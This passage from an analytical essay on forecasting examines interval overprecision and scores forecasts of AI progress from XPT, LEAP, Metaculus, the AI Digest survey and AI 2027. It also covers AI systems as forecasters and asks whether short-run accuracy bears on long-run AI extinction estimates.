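Differences in feedback may not explain the differences in calibration. The project's volunteers regularly saw their Brier scores, while participants in every group that Friedman surveyed told him that such feedback was new to them. But the volunteers were well calibrated from the start and didn't improve with more years in the tournament. The Canadian analysts erred on the side of caution even without systematic feedback. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most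 intelligence organisations don't track how accurate their forecasts are.

Who took part and which questions they answered probably matter more. The volunteers had signed up for a forecasting contest and could skip questions they knew little about. The Canadians wrote about regions they had studied for years and could leave out claims they had no basis for judging. Friedman's officials had to rate whatever was on the survey, and in most groups more than 90% took part, including people with no interest in forecasting.

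The officials also had far less time. The survey, scoring and individual feedback together took about twenty minutes per group, so the officials spent well under a minute on each statement. Most project volunteers spent several hours a week on their forecasts, and the Canadian analysts consulted colleagues before a manager reviewed their work.

Mandel and Barnes favour accountability as an explanation for the analysts' underconfidence. The analysts had to defend their forecasts to managers and senior officials, who would remember a confident mistake. They were also more underconfident on subjects that mattered more to policymakers, which fits this explanation. Experts who answer an anonymous survey don't have this reason to be cautious.

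Across these studies, researchers randomly assigned only training and teamwork, so nobody can say how much each of the other differences contributed. However, people who answer a quick online survey about AI work in conditions much closer to those of Friedman's officials than to those of the Canadian analysts.

### Intervals for quantities

People are usually worse calibrated when they give an interval for an unknown number than when they state a probability. *Overconfidence in Estimation* (1991) describes a classic experiment in which Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked participants for percentiles for values such as US egg production in 1965. LEAP also asks for percentiles. Participants were supposed to be 98% sure of their widest intervals, so about 20 in 1,000 should have missed the true value, but 426 did.

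*Overconfidence in interval estimates*, by McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, reports that people's 90% intervals typically contain the true value about 50% of the time, with most earlier results between 30% and 60%. The study also asked information technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego, about both the IT industry and the university. Each group's intervals on its own subject had midpoints closer to the truth but were also narrower, so experts missed about as often as novices. An AI expert's interval may therefore be centred on a better estimate than an outsider's and still be just as likely to miss.

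Soll and Klayman (2004) found that people's intervals were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be. If a forecaster's uncertainty follows a bell curve and her central estimate is unbiased, a 90% interval that narrow contains the truth about half the time, which matches the typical result. Soll and Klayman found much less overconfidence when people chose between two answers and said how sure they were.

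### Asking in a different way

The way a researcher asks for an interval changes how often it contains the truth. Soll and Klayman asked some people for a range they were 80% sure of. Others named a value they were 90% sure was too low, then separately a value they were 90% sure was too high. Both methods ask for an 80% interval, since the separate limits leave a 10% chance of a miss at each end. The single ranges contained the truth 39% of the time, while the intervals between separate limits did so 57% of the time. Soll and Klayman suggest that thinking about each limit separately brings more evidence to mind.

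Haran, Moore and Morewedge showed people the full range of possible answers, divided into sections, and asked for the probability that the answer fell in each one. Overprecision fell significantly. People who had done this also considered a wider range of values when they later gave ordinary 90% intervals. Haran found that the method produced higher hit rates than asking directly for a 90% interval or for 5th and 95th percentiles. The Good Judgment Project also had its volunteers assign a probability to every possible outcome, which may have helped their calibration.

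Another approach is to let experts choose a realistic range first and then say how confident they are in it. In a study quoted in *How To Survey Confidence*, 80% intervals made this way contained the true value 68% of the time, which is still too low but much better than usual.

*When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain* (Teigen and Jørgensen, 2005) found that people give intervals of about the same width whether they are asked for high or low confidence. On a bell curve, a 90% interval should be about 2.4 times as wide as a 50% interval, so if people give the same interval for both, it may be roughly right at 50% but must be far too narrow at 90%. Many participants seemed to know that their "90%" intervals were too narrow. When asked how sure they were of them, they often said 50% or less. Surveys that ask for 25th and 75th percentiles, as LEAP does, may therefore suffer less from overprecision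 than those that ask for 90% intervals.

Forecasters can also widen their intervals by rule. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025) tries this on the career passing yards of the American football player Tom Brady. The first guess is 20,000 to 100,000, whose geometric mean is about 45,000, so each end is a factor of about 2.25 from the middle. Raising that factor to the power of 1.5 gives about 3.4, which widens the interval to 13,000 to 150,000. The true figure, 89,214, was already inside the original interval. Such a rule should help the typical person but would make a calibrated forecaster's intervals too wide, so it is worth checking one's own record before using it.

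### Checking twenty intervals

A calibrated forecaster who gives twenty 90% intervals should expect two misses, but could easily have more by chance. The table shows the chance of various results for a calibrated forecaster, for one whose "90%" intervals contain the truth 80% of the time, and for one with the typical hit rate of 50%. These figures hold only if the misses are independent.

| Misses out of 20 | Calibrated (90%) | Mildly overprecise (80%) | Typical (50%) |
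|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 32% | 79% | over 99% |
| 4 or more | 13% | 59% | over 99% |
| 5 or more | 4% | 37% | 99% |
| 6 or more | 1% | 20% | 98% |

Five misses in twenty intervals is a reasonable threshold for evidence of overprecision, because a calibrated forecaster would rarely miss that many and someone with the typical hit rate almost always would. Twenty intervals are therefore enough to detect this error, which most people make. Exactly four misses are mildly reassuring to a reader who suspected a hit rate of 50%, since a calibrated forecaster is about nineteen times as likely to get that result as someone with that hit rate.

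Mild overprecision is much harder to detect than severe overprecision. A forecaster whose 90% intervals contain the truth 80% of the time has a 63% chance of missing fewer than five times in 20. A test that used 100 intervals and a threshold of 16 misses would still wrongly flag a calibrated forecaster about 4% of the time, but it would catch the mildly overprecise one 87% of the time. Someone who publishes ten intervals a year would need a decade to produce 100.

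## How forecasts about AI progress have turned out

Forecasts about AI can be biased in one direction, as when most people expect slower progress than occurs. They can also be badly calibrated, with probabilities that are too extreme or intervals that are too narrow. Either fault can occur without the other. A panel that predicts every test score five points too low is biased towards slow progress, but its 90% intervals may still contain every result. A panel whose errors cancel out on average is unbiased, but its intervals can be so narrow that they miss nearly every result. A few results are enough to suggest bias, but checking calibration takes many more, and most published forecasts about AI don't include the intervals needed to check it.

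### The first XPT results

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. They concerned AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. These are the probabilities that each group gave in 2022 to what later happened on four AI questions:

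| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million tonnes from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

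On all of these questions, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Their better result on AI may therefore come as much from a general expectation of fast progress as from knowledge of the field. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants with two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either rule, although they did far better than educated members of the public. The institute explains that many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which both rules predict well. A no-change rule would have done badly on the AI tests, where scores rose faster than almost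 anyone expected.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend. Taking a median helps because people's errors partly cancel out, but it can't remove an error that most of them share, such as expecting too little from language models.

### Why four questions don't make a calibration curve

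The superforecasters gave these outcomes about 10% on average, and all four happened. That is not enough to show that the group was badly calibrated, because the institute presents these four results as surprises, and anyone's forecasts look bad if one examines only the surprising outcomes. Researchers would need dozens of claims that the group rated near 10%, including the ones that turned out false, to test its calibration.

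For the three test scores, a low probability is a sign of error only if it covers every score at least as high as the actual one. A forecaster who divides the possible scores into ten bands and considers them all equally likely will give 10% to whichever band turns out to be right, without having made any mistake.

Suppose the percentages do mean this. If the four outcomes were independent, all four would happen in about one in 32,000 cases for a calibrated group with the superforecasters' probabilities, and in about one in 500 for a calibrated group with the experts'. But all four depend on general progress in language models, so in the extreme case a single advance could bring about all of them. The chance of all four would then equal the chance of the least likely one, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. Depending on how closely the outcomes are linked, the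 same record can be overwhelming evidence of bad calibration or the result of one fairly unlikely surprise.

The next batch of XPT questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. More results would help show whether people's short-run accuracy is related to their estimates of long-run risk, as there is no clear relation in the 38 questions resolved so far.

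### LEAP forecasts that AI has overtaken

LEAP's forecasts are more recent, but AI systems have already reached some of the levels that panelists expected years later. In November and December 2025, panelists forecast the best score any AI would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, nearly five years early.

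The miss looks less dramatic when counted in problems, because the set contained only 15, as a reader of the institute's report points out. When panelists made their forecasts, each of the four leading models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 later solved five, while the median forecast for 2026 amounted to about two. The score is also only a rough measure of ability. If the 15 are a random sample of similar problems, a 95% error bar around GPT-5.2's score of 33% runs from about 15% to 58%. The forecast for 2026 was still wrong, because the institute will settle the question by the best score on any set, which can no longer be below 33%.

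Panelists were closer on METR's time horizon for software tasks. On April 20, 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute asked what it would be by the end of the year, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for the preview of Mythos. In less than three weeks, the horizon had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of December. The experts' median will prove too high only if no other model beats Mythos by about 20 minutes before the year ends.

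These two examples probably exaggerate how often LEAP's panelists underestimate AI progress. Both questions are about the best result achieved by a deadline. A forecast that is too low is proved wrong as soon as a result exceeds it, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline has passed. So every forecast proved wrong before the deadline will be an underestimate, even if half of the panel's forecasts are too high.

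The two questions also provide little evidence about calibration, because the institute's summaries give the median forecasts without the 25th and 75th percentiles. Readers therefore can't check whether the outcomes fell inside the panelists' intervals. The summaries do give the median expert's 50% interval for the value of leading AI companies per employee in 2026, which is $13 million to $21 million. Readers can check that interval once the 2026 figures are out.

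### A survey about the end of 2025

Forecasts that all fall due on the same day avoid the problem of early failures. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, about where AI would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, published a review of the results:

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
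|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
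| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two of the five test forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. The overestimate, for SWE-bench Verified, is larger than it looks because OpenAI's o3 raised the best score to 71.7% while the survey was open. From that starting point, the median forecast implied a gain of about 16 points, but the actual gain was about 9. Some forecasters had argued that AI companies would work hard on this test, and that scores usually rise quickly to their ceiling once they pass the middle of the scale.

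Forecasters who explained their low answers for Cybench often failed to extend the existing trend. Many also thought that companies would be reluctant to publish high scores, which would draw attention to their models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, so their forecasts depended partly on what they expected companies to publish.

The median forecast for revenue was about half the actual figure. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an outdated figure for OpenAI. But Epoch calculates that even with the correct starting total of $6.4 billion, someone who expected revenue to triple would have forecast $19.2 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold. Public concern about technology, by contrast, grew much less than the median forecaster expected.

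The survey also covered the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models. The median forecasts were 60% for a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity, 65% for the same rise in autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high in help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three rises happened. The average Brier score of these medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering "50%" each time. Three related judgements by one company are far too few to show bad calibration, but the 30% forecast treated a rise that did happen as unlikely. Many forecasters had doubted that models could meaningfully help people without expertise.

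Most respondents already took fast AI progress seriously. The AI Digest had recruited them mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X, and half of them expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. This half made higher forecasts on tests such as FrontierMath but was about as accurate overall as the respondents who expected it later, so a year of results did little to show which group was right about 2030. Epoch compared the outcomes only with median forecasts, not with intervals, so its review is evidence only of whether forecasts were too high or too low.

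### The grading of AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI fully automates coding in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. It estimated that quantitative progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

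The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's value reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the leading company's did in the scenario. Its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. Forecasts in the AI Digest survey were also too high for SWE-bench Verified and too low for revenue.

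The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. The project grouped its predictions into categories and averaged those, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on how the averaging was done. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project prefers the categories because seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power, which it considers less informative than what AI can do. This is sensible, but the people who made the predictions chose the method after the results were in.

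Their grade for METR's time horizon varies even more. At 80% success, the horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central version of the project's forecasting model, adjusted to match the scenario's dates. It grew only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the project's published graph, which contained an error. The lower figure is suited to grading what readers saw in April 2025, and the higher one to testing the model.

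If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the move from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of during 2027. The project expects growth in computing power and in the number of researchers to slow, so it estimated a slightly later period, from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Neither calculation tests the scenario's central claim, because nobody yet knows whether automated coding would lead to superintelligence that quickly.

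A scenario describes a single path and gives no range that the outcome could fall within. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted it to be as plausible as possible for something so detailed. Its overall timeline was close to what the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, considered the median when they began writing. A separate document, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland, Jurkovic and FutureSearch, 2025), gave probabilities. It put a substantial chance on AI matching the best human programmers in or before 2027, assuming no catastrophe, deliberate slowdown or major disruption to supply chains. That forecast has not yet resolved.

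The project's own dates became later during 2025. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo then moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for software work. AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the dates have since become slightly earlier again. These revisions show how the forecasters responded to new evidence, but they don't show that any of the dates was wrong, because that depends on what actually happens.

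### Metaculus's record on AI

Metaculus has resolved enough AI questions to test its calibration. Charles Dillon's *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* used the users' combined forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer became obvious. For the sixteen resolved questions about quantities, the 50% intervals should have contained about eight of the outcomes but contained only two. If the questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster's intervals would contain two or fewer about 0.2% of the time.

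Dillon sorted the outcomes of these 16 questions by whether they suggested faster or slower AI progress (or less or more safety) than the forecast, and found eight of each. The users' central forecasts were not biased either way, but their intervals were much too narrow. Only two outcomes fell inside the intervals, and both were counts of papers published on a topic, which people can forecast quite well by extending a trend. Other quantities depended on events outside AI. For example, demand from bitcoin miners pushed up the price of graphics chips and put one outcome far outside the expected range.

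The forecasts on 41 yes-or-no questions about whether some development would occur by a certain date implied that about 17 would happen, but only 11 did. Dillon calculated a 2.5% chance of 11 or fewer if the questions were independent. The true chance is higher, because generally slow progress could delay many developments at once. The average Brier score was 0.2027, almost exactly the 0.2032 that a calibrated forecaster giving these probabilities would expect, so a forecaster can get the expected score and still predict too many events.

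Forecasts of dates are easy to misread for the same reason as LEAP's early failures. Of 41 questions about when something would happen, seven had resolved, six of them earlier than the median forecast. This isn't strong evidence of unexpectedly fast progress, because questions about developments that were running late hadn't resolved yet. Dillon therefore looked at the five developments that forecasters had given at least a 75% chance of happening by then. Only two had happened, although commenters thought that a third should perhaps have counted. If anything, these few questions suggest that forecasters expected progress too soon.

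In 2023 Metaculus published an analysis of its forecasts on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI. The users' combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.207, and a version that gives more weight to people with good records scored 0.182. Both beat the 0.25 for always answering "50%". The analysts simulated a perfectly calibrated crowd giving the same probabilities and found that it would score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. They therefore could not rule out perfect calibration, but they didn't claim that the crowd had achieved it. The four XPT questions are too few to settle whether forecasters are well calibrated, since even 64 questions left this open.

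The analysis also covered 88 questions about quantities and dates. For these, Metaculus used a score that works like a Brier score averaged over every possible threshold, such as "below 10" or "below 11". Users scored 0.096, while treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely would have scored 0.172. This is consistent with Dillon's finding, because an interval can be much too narrow and still be close enough to the truth to beat that baseline. A Metaculus analyst acknowledged in a reply to readers that the worst forecasts on these questions were overconfident.

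A reader pointed out that Metaculus had a conflict of interest in assessing itself and asked for the data and code so that others could repeat the analysis. The analyst offered to share the code but had not yet made it public. Both studies predate the 2025 test results and revenue figures, so they can't show whether forecasters on the site have since learned to give wider intervals.

### AI systems as forecasters

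AI systems now make forecasts too, and researchers compare them with skilled human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test in which AI systems give probabilities for events that haven't happened yet. A program generates about half the questions from data such as share prices and economic statistics. Others come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, whose questions more often concern unusual events.

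In the summer of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The test of equal accuracy gave a *p*-value of 0.41 for the best system, from the company Cassi AI, and values between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These results are consistent with equal accuracy but don't prove it. The institute says its evidence fits parity better than it fits an AI lead.

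The company Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, had objected to such comparisons earlier in the year. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), it drew on criticisms by members of the LEAP panel:

- The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, while AI systems answer new ones. A statistical adjustment for difficulty connects the two sets, but it adds uncertainty.
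- Many questions concern weather, sport or finance, where access to data matters more than judgement.
- Developers enter many AI systems, so one may eventually pass the superforecasters by luck.

Another of Good Judgment's arguments no longer holds. Superforecasters were still almost 50% more accurate than the best AI system on market questions when it made that argument, but Cassi's system now ranks above them there. Luck is also a weaker explanation now for the results on questions generated from data, because 17 entries rank above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard. The objection to the 2024 baseline still stands. The institute itself warns that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned to collect new superforecaster answers in the autumn of 2026.

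Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* avoids the problem of an old baseline. Between January and April 2026, ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems ("bots") answered the same 99 questions. Metaculus chose the bots by their results on other questions, hid the professionals' answers from them, and combined each group's forecasts into a team forecast. The bot team's average score against the professional team was −1.25 (95% interval: −4.87 to 2.37), where zero means equal accuracy.

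The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome divided by the professional team's. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −1.25 corresponds to the bots giving the outcome about 79% when the professionals gave it 80%. A year earlier the bots scored −20, or about 65% against 80%. The professionals' lead is now small enough to be due to chance. But nine of the ten professionals individually outscored every bot. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, while the bots had an hour and a half.

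In both comparisons, the accuracy of the best AI systems is now close to that of skilled people on questions that resolve within months. Neither comparison shows how well calibrated these systems are, because accuracy scores combine calibration with the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. One experiment on mathematics measured the two separately.

### Predicting its own success

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to give a probability for each. The same model then tried to solve them over about three weeks. The researchers excluded 13 problems, for reasons such as an existing solution or a flawed statement.

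On the remaining 87, the average stated chance was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. The model solved nine, or 10.3%:

| Stated chance | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0 |

The model's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.351, much worse than the 0.25 for answering "50%" every time. Giving every conjecture 10%, based only on the overall success rate, would have scored about 0.09. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model repeatedly treated a plausible reduction to a simpler problem as a full proof. Its most confident forecast was 90%, for a problem it reduced to a set of inequalities that it then couldn't prove.

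Yet the model's ranking of the problems was informative. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved conjecture, the solved one has the higher stated probability about 71% of the time. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. A mathematician with time for only 17 problems would do much better to follow the ranking than to choose at random, though most of the 17 would probably remain unsolved.

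The results may not extend to other forecasts. The model chose the problems itself and kept only those it rated at 50% or higher, so its accuracy at lower probabilities is unknown. Some conjectures were closely related, and a single line of argument solved three of them. The task also differs from forecasting world events, where a model can look up how often similar things have happened.

A user could try to correct the model's probabilities with this record, much as Mandel and Barnes did for the Canadian analysts, but the correction would have to be large and in the opposite direction. A conjecture that the model rates between 80% and 89% would get a corrected probability of about 38%. That figure comes from only eight problems, and its 95% error bar runs from about 14% to 69%.

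## Whether short-run accuracy supports distant or untestable claims

Most of the AI forecasts that researchers have scored were resolved within about three years. The most disputed claims are about the year 2100, or about matters such as machine consciousness that may never be possible to check. A forecaster's good short-run record supports their views on these claims only if the same skill applies to them, and there is little direct evidence on whether it does.

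### The XPT's null result

The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the XPT, tested whether people who forecast well in the short run hold different views about long-run risks. It compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions that had answers by then with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

In the XPT, superforecasters and experts have so far been about equally accurate on short-run questions, and accuracy was unrelated to beliefs about risk. These results don't support preferring the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by AI to the experts' 3% on the grounds that superforecasters have better records. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor lean towards that preference, citing past research in which trained forecasters beat specialists.

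But 38 questions are too few to show that skill is irrelevant, because luck affects the scores and weakens their correlation with anything else. Suppose the true correlation between skill and risk estimates is 0.3, and luck accounts for three-quarters of the variance in short-run scores. The expected correlation in the data is then 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15. With 169 participants, that is roughly the smallest significant correlation, so the study would miss the relationship about half the time. It would rarely miss a true correlation of 0.6, which would appear in the data as about 0.3. On these assumptions, the null result is decent evidence against a strong relationship but weak evidence against a modest one.

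Combining the topics may also have hidden a link between accuracy and estimates of AI risk. People who expected fast technological progress did well on the AI questions and badly on the climate technology ones. If they also gave higher estimates of AI risk, those estimates could be linked to greater accuracy on AI and lower accuracy on climate technology, and the two links would partly cancel out.

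Even a clear correlation would have been hard to interpret, because predicting no change was a good strategy on most of the 38 questions. Someone who always expects things to stay as they are will therefore tend to score well in the short run and give a low probability of extinction, whether or not extinction is unlikely. The XPT questions that resolve in 2030 won't remove this difficulty.

### Forecasts made decades ago

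Researchers can also find and score old long-range forecasts, but this has taught them little. According to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, many are too vague to judge, and a study the foundation commissioned on such forecasts produced results that were hard to learn from.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The most common answer, from experts and non-experts alike, was 15 to 25 years after the prediction. The experts disagreed widely with one another, and their predictions resembled both the non-experts' and older ones that had already failed. This is a good reason to distrust a confident date from someone whose only qualification is knowledge of AI. The analysis doesn't test whether short-run accuracy carries over to distant predictions, because that would require a scored short-run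 record for each person. A prediction can also resemble failed ones and still be correct, since people who always say "in 20 years" will eventually be right. Sarma and colleagues still count the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting.

The best evidence on forecasts spanning decades comes from world politics rather than AI. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997. Participants estimated the probability that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also forecast whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gives forecasters some hope of predicting them 25 years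 ahead.

On nuclear weapons, specialists were more accurate than the other participants, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. Always predicting no change would have scored about 0.08, because 10 of the 126 combinations of country, starting year and horizon ended with a new declared nuclear power. On borders, specialists did no better than the others (0.097 against 0.092). Errors grew with the horizon on both subjects, but two and a half times as fast for borders. Accuracy therefore lasted longer on nuclear weapons, where expertise had helped in the shorter forecasts.

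*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up article, measures how well participants distinguished cases in which a country went nuclear from cases in which it didn't. When one case of each kind is picked at random, specialists' 25-year forecasts gave the higher probability to the case in which the country went nuclear about 97% of the time, and generalists' forecasts did so about 89% of the time. The article suggests that such high accuracy over so long a horizon arose because the questions were relatively easy, because these professionals were unusually gifted, or most likely a bit of both.

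The results rest on very little data. Only four of the 13 participants in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 were nuclear specialists. All ten positive outcomes come from three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Participants answered quickly on a scale with steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and his co-authors list most of these problems themselves and say the study is mainly valuable for prompting better ones.

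The scores also depend on which events happened to occur. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear bomb before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. Scores based on a single course of history can therefore overstate one group's skill, particularly when the events are rare and a few of them determine the result.

These findings suggest that some long-range forecasts can be accurate, but they give much less reason to trust forecasts of extinction by AI. A specialist in 1988 could study which countries had enrichment plants, hostile neighbours and abandoned weapons programmes, and what earlier nuclear powers had done, while forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable cases to study.

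A formula that Tetlock and colleagues use to check whether forecasts are consistent also shows how much a long-run estimate can depend on untested beliefs. If an event has a constant chance *f* each year and the years are independent, its chance of happening at least once in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. A 1% annual risk of nuclear war becomes 63.4% over a century. The XPT experts' median for extinction by AI was 0.02% by 2030, or about 0.0025% a year. At that rate the risk by 2100 would be only 0.2%, but their median for 2100 was 3%. The superforecasters' figure for 2100 is hundreds of times what their figure for 2030 would imply. Both groups evidently expected the danger to come mostly from later, more powerful systems. So even a perfect record on AI up to 2030 would leave most of the reasoning behind the 3% untested.

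### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

The forecasts for 2100 also involve much smaller probabilities than most scored questions. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a track record can't reveal a habit of exaggerating small risks.

Forecasters F and G both know the true probability *p* of every event they are asked about, and *p* is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. F always reports *p*. G does the same unless *p* is below 1%, in which case she reports 1%. F is the better forecaster. How many questions would each have to answer before F had a 95% chance of getting the better average score?

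G's minimum is ε = 0.01. F and G differ only when *p* is below ε, which happens on a fraction ε of questions. On those questions, F's expected advantage is about ε/4 under the logarithmic score and ε²/3 under the Brier score. Averaged over all questions, the advantage is about ε²/4 (0.000025) under the logarithmic score and ε³/3 (0.00000033) under the Brier score.

Luck easily outweighs such small differences. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a score on one question at about 0.1, so an average over *N* questions varies by about √(0.1/*N*). For this to be smaller than F's advantage, *N* must be on the order of 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score. With ε = 0.01, that is a hundred million and a trillion questions, respectively. They give these as orders of magnitude, and including the omitted constants raises them to about two billion and two trillion. Narayanan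 and Kapoor conclude that nobody could ever detect G's habit.

The numbers are so large because F and G forecast different events. Nearly all the luck comes from events with probabilities above 1%, on which the two are equally good but one happens to get more favorable outcomes. If they forecast the same events, their scores on those questions would be identical and this luck would cancel out.

The calculation for shared events isn't in the essay, but it is short. On an event with *p* below 1%, F's logarithmic score is better than G's by 0.0025 on average, and the difference varies with a standard deviation of about 0.05. F has a 95% chance of being ahead when 0.0025 is 1.645 times 0.05/√*N*, which gives an *N* of about 1,100. If only one question in a hundred is about such an event, F and G need a hundred times as many. The same method works for the Brier score:

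| What F and G forecast | Questions needed, logarithmic | Questions needed, Brier |
|---|---|---|
| Different events, any probability (Narayanan and Kapoor) | about 100 million | about 1 trillion |
| The same events, any probability | about 110,000 | about 80,000 |
| The same events, all with probabilities below 1% | about 1,100 | about 800 |

The last row is easy to check by counting. If 1,000 independent events have probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1%, about five will happen, but G's forecast of 1% for each implies about ten.

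Large exaggerations are even easier to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a forecaster who puts a risk at 1% with one who puts it at one in a million. Suppose the two disagree this way about 300 separate events, such as accidents at 300 similar factories, and the true rate is one in a million. Almost certainly, none of the events will happen. If each had a 1% chance, the probability of no events would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so this outcome is about 20 times as likely under the second forecaster's figure as under the first's. If there were 1,000 factories and none had an accident, that outcome would be more than 20,000 times as likely under the second figure.

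A tendency to inflate small risks can be detected, although Narayanan and Kapoor say it can't. To detect it, an organisation would have to ask all its forecasters the same several hundred questions about unlikely and fairly independent events. Existing records probably don't reveal the tendency, because IARPA, for example, thought questions about unlikely events were too easy for its tournaments.

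A forecast of extinction from AI is still untestable, because there is only one outcome to observe. If one forecaster gives extinction by 2100 a 0.38% chance and another gives it 3%, they give survival 99.62% and 97%. If humanity survives, a reader who initially trusted them equally should then favour the first by about 50.7 to 49.3. Counting each year of survival as a separate test doesn't help, because each forecaster's yearly survival probabilities multiply to the same 99.62% or 97%. Many safe years with weak AI also provide little evidence about the first year with much stronger AI.

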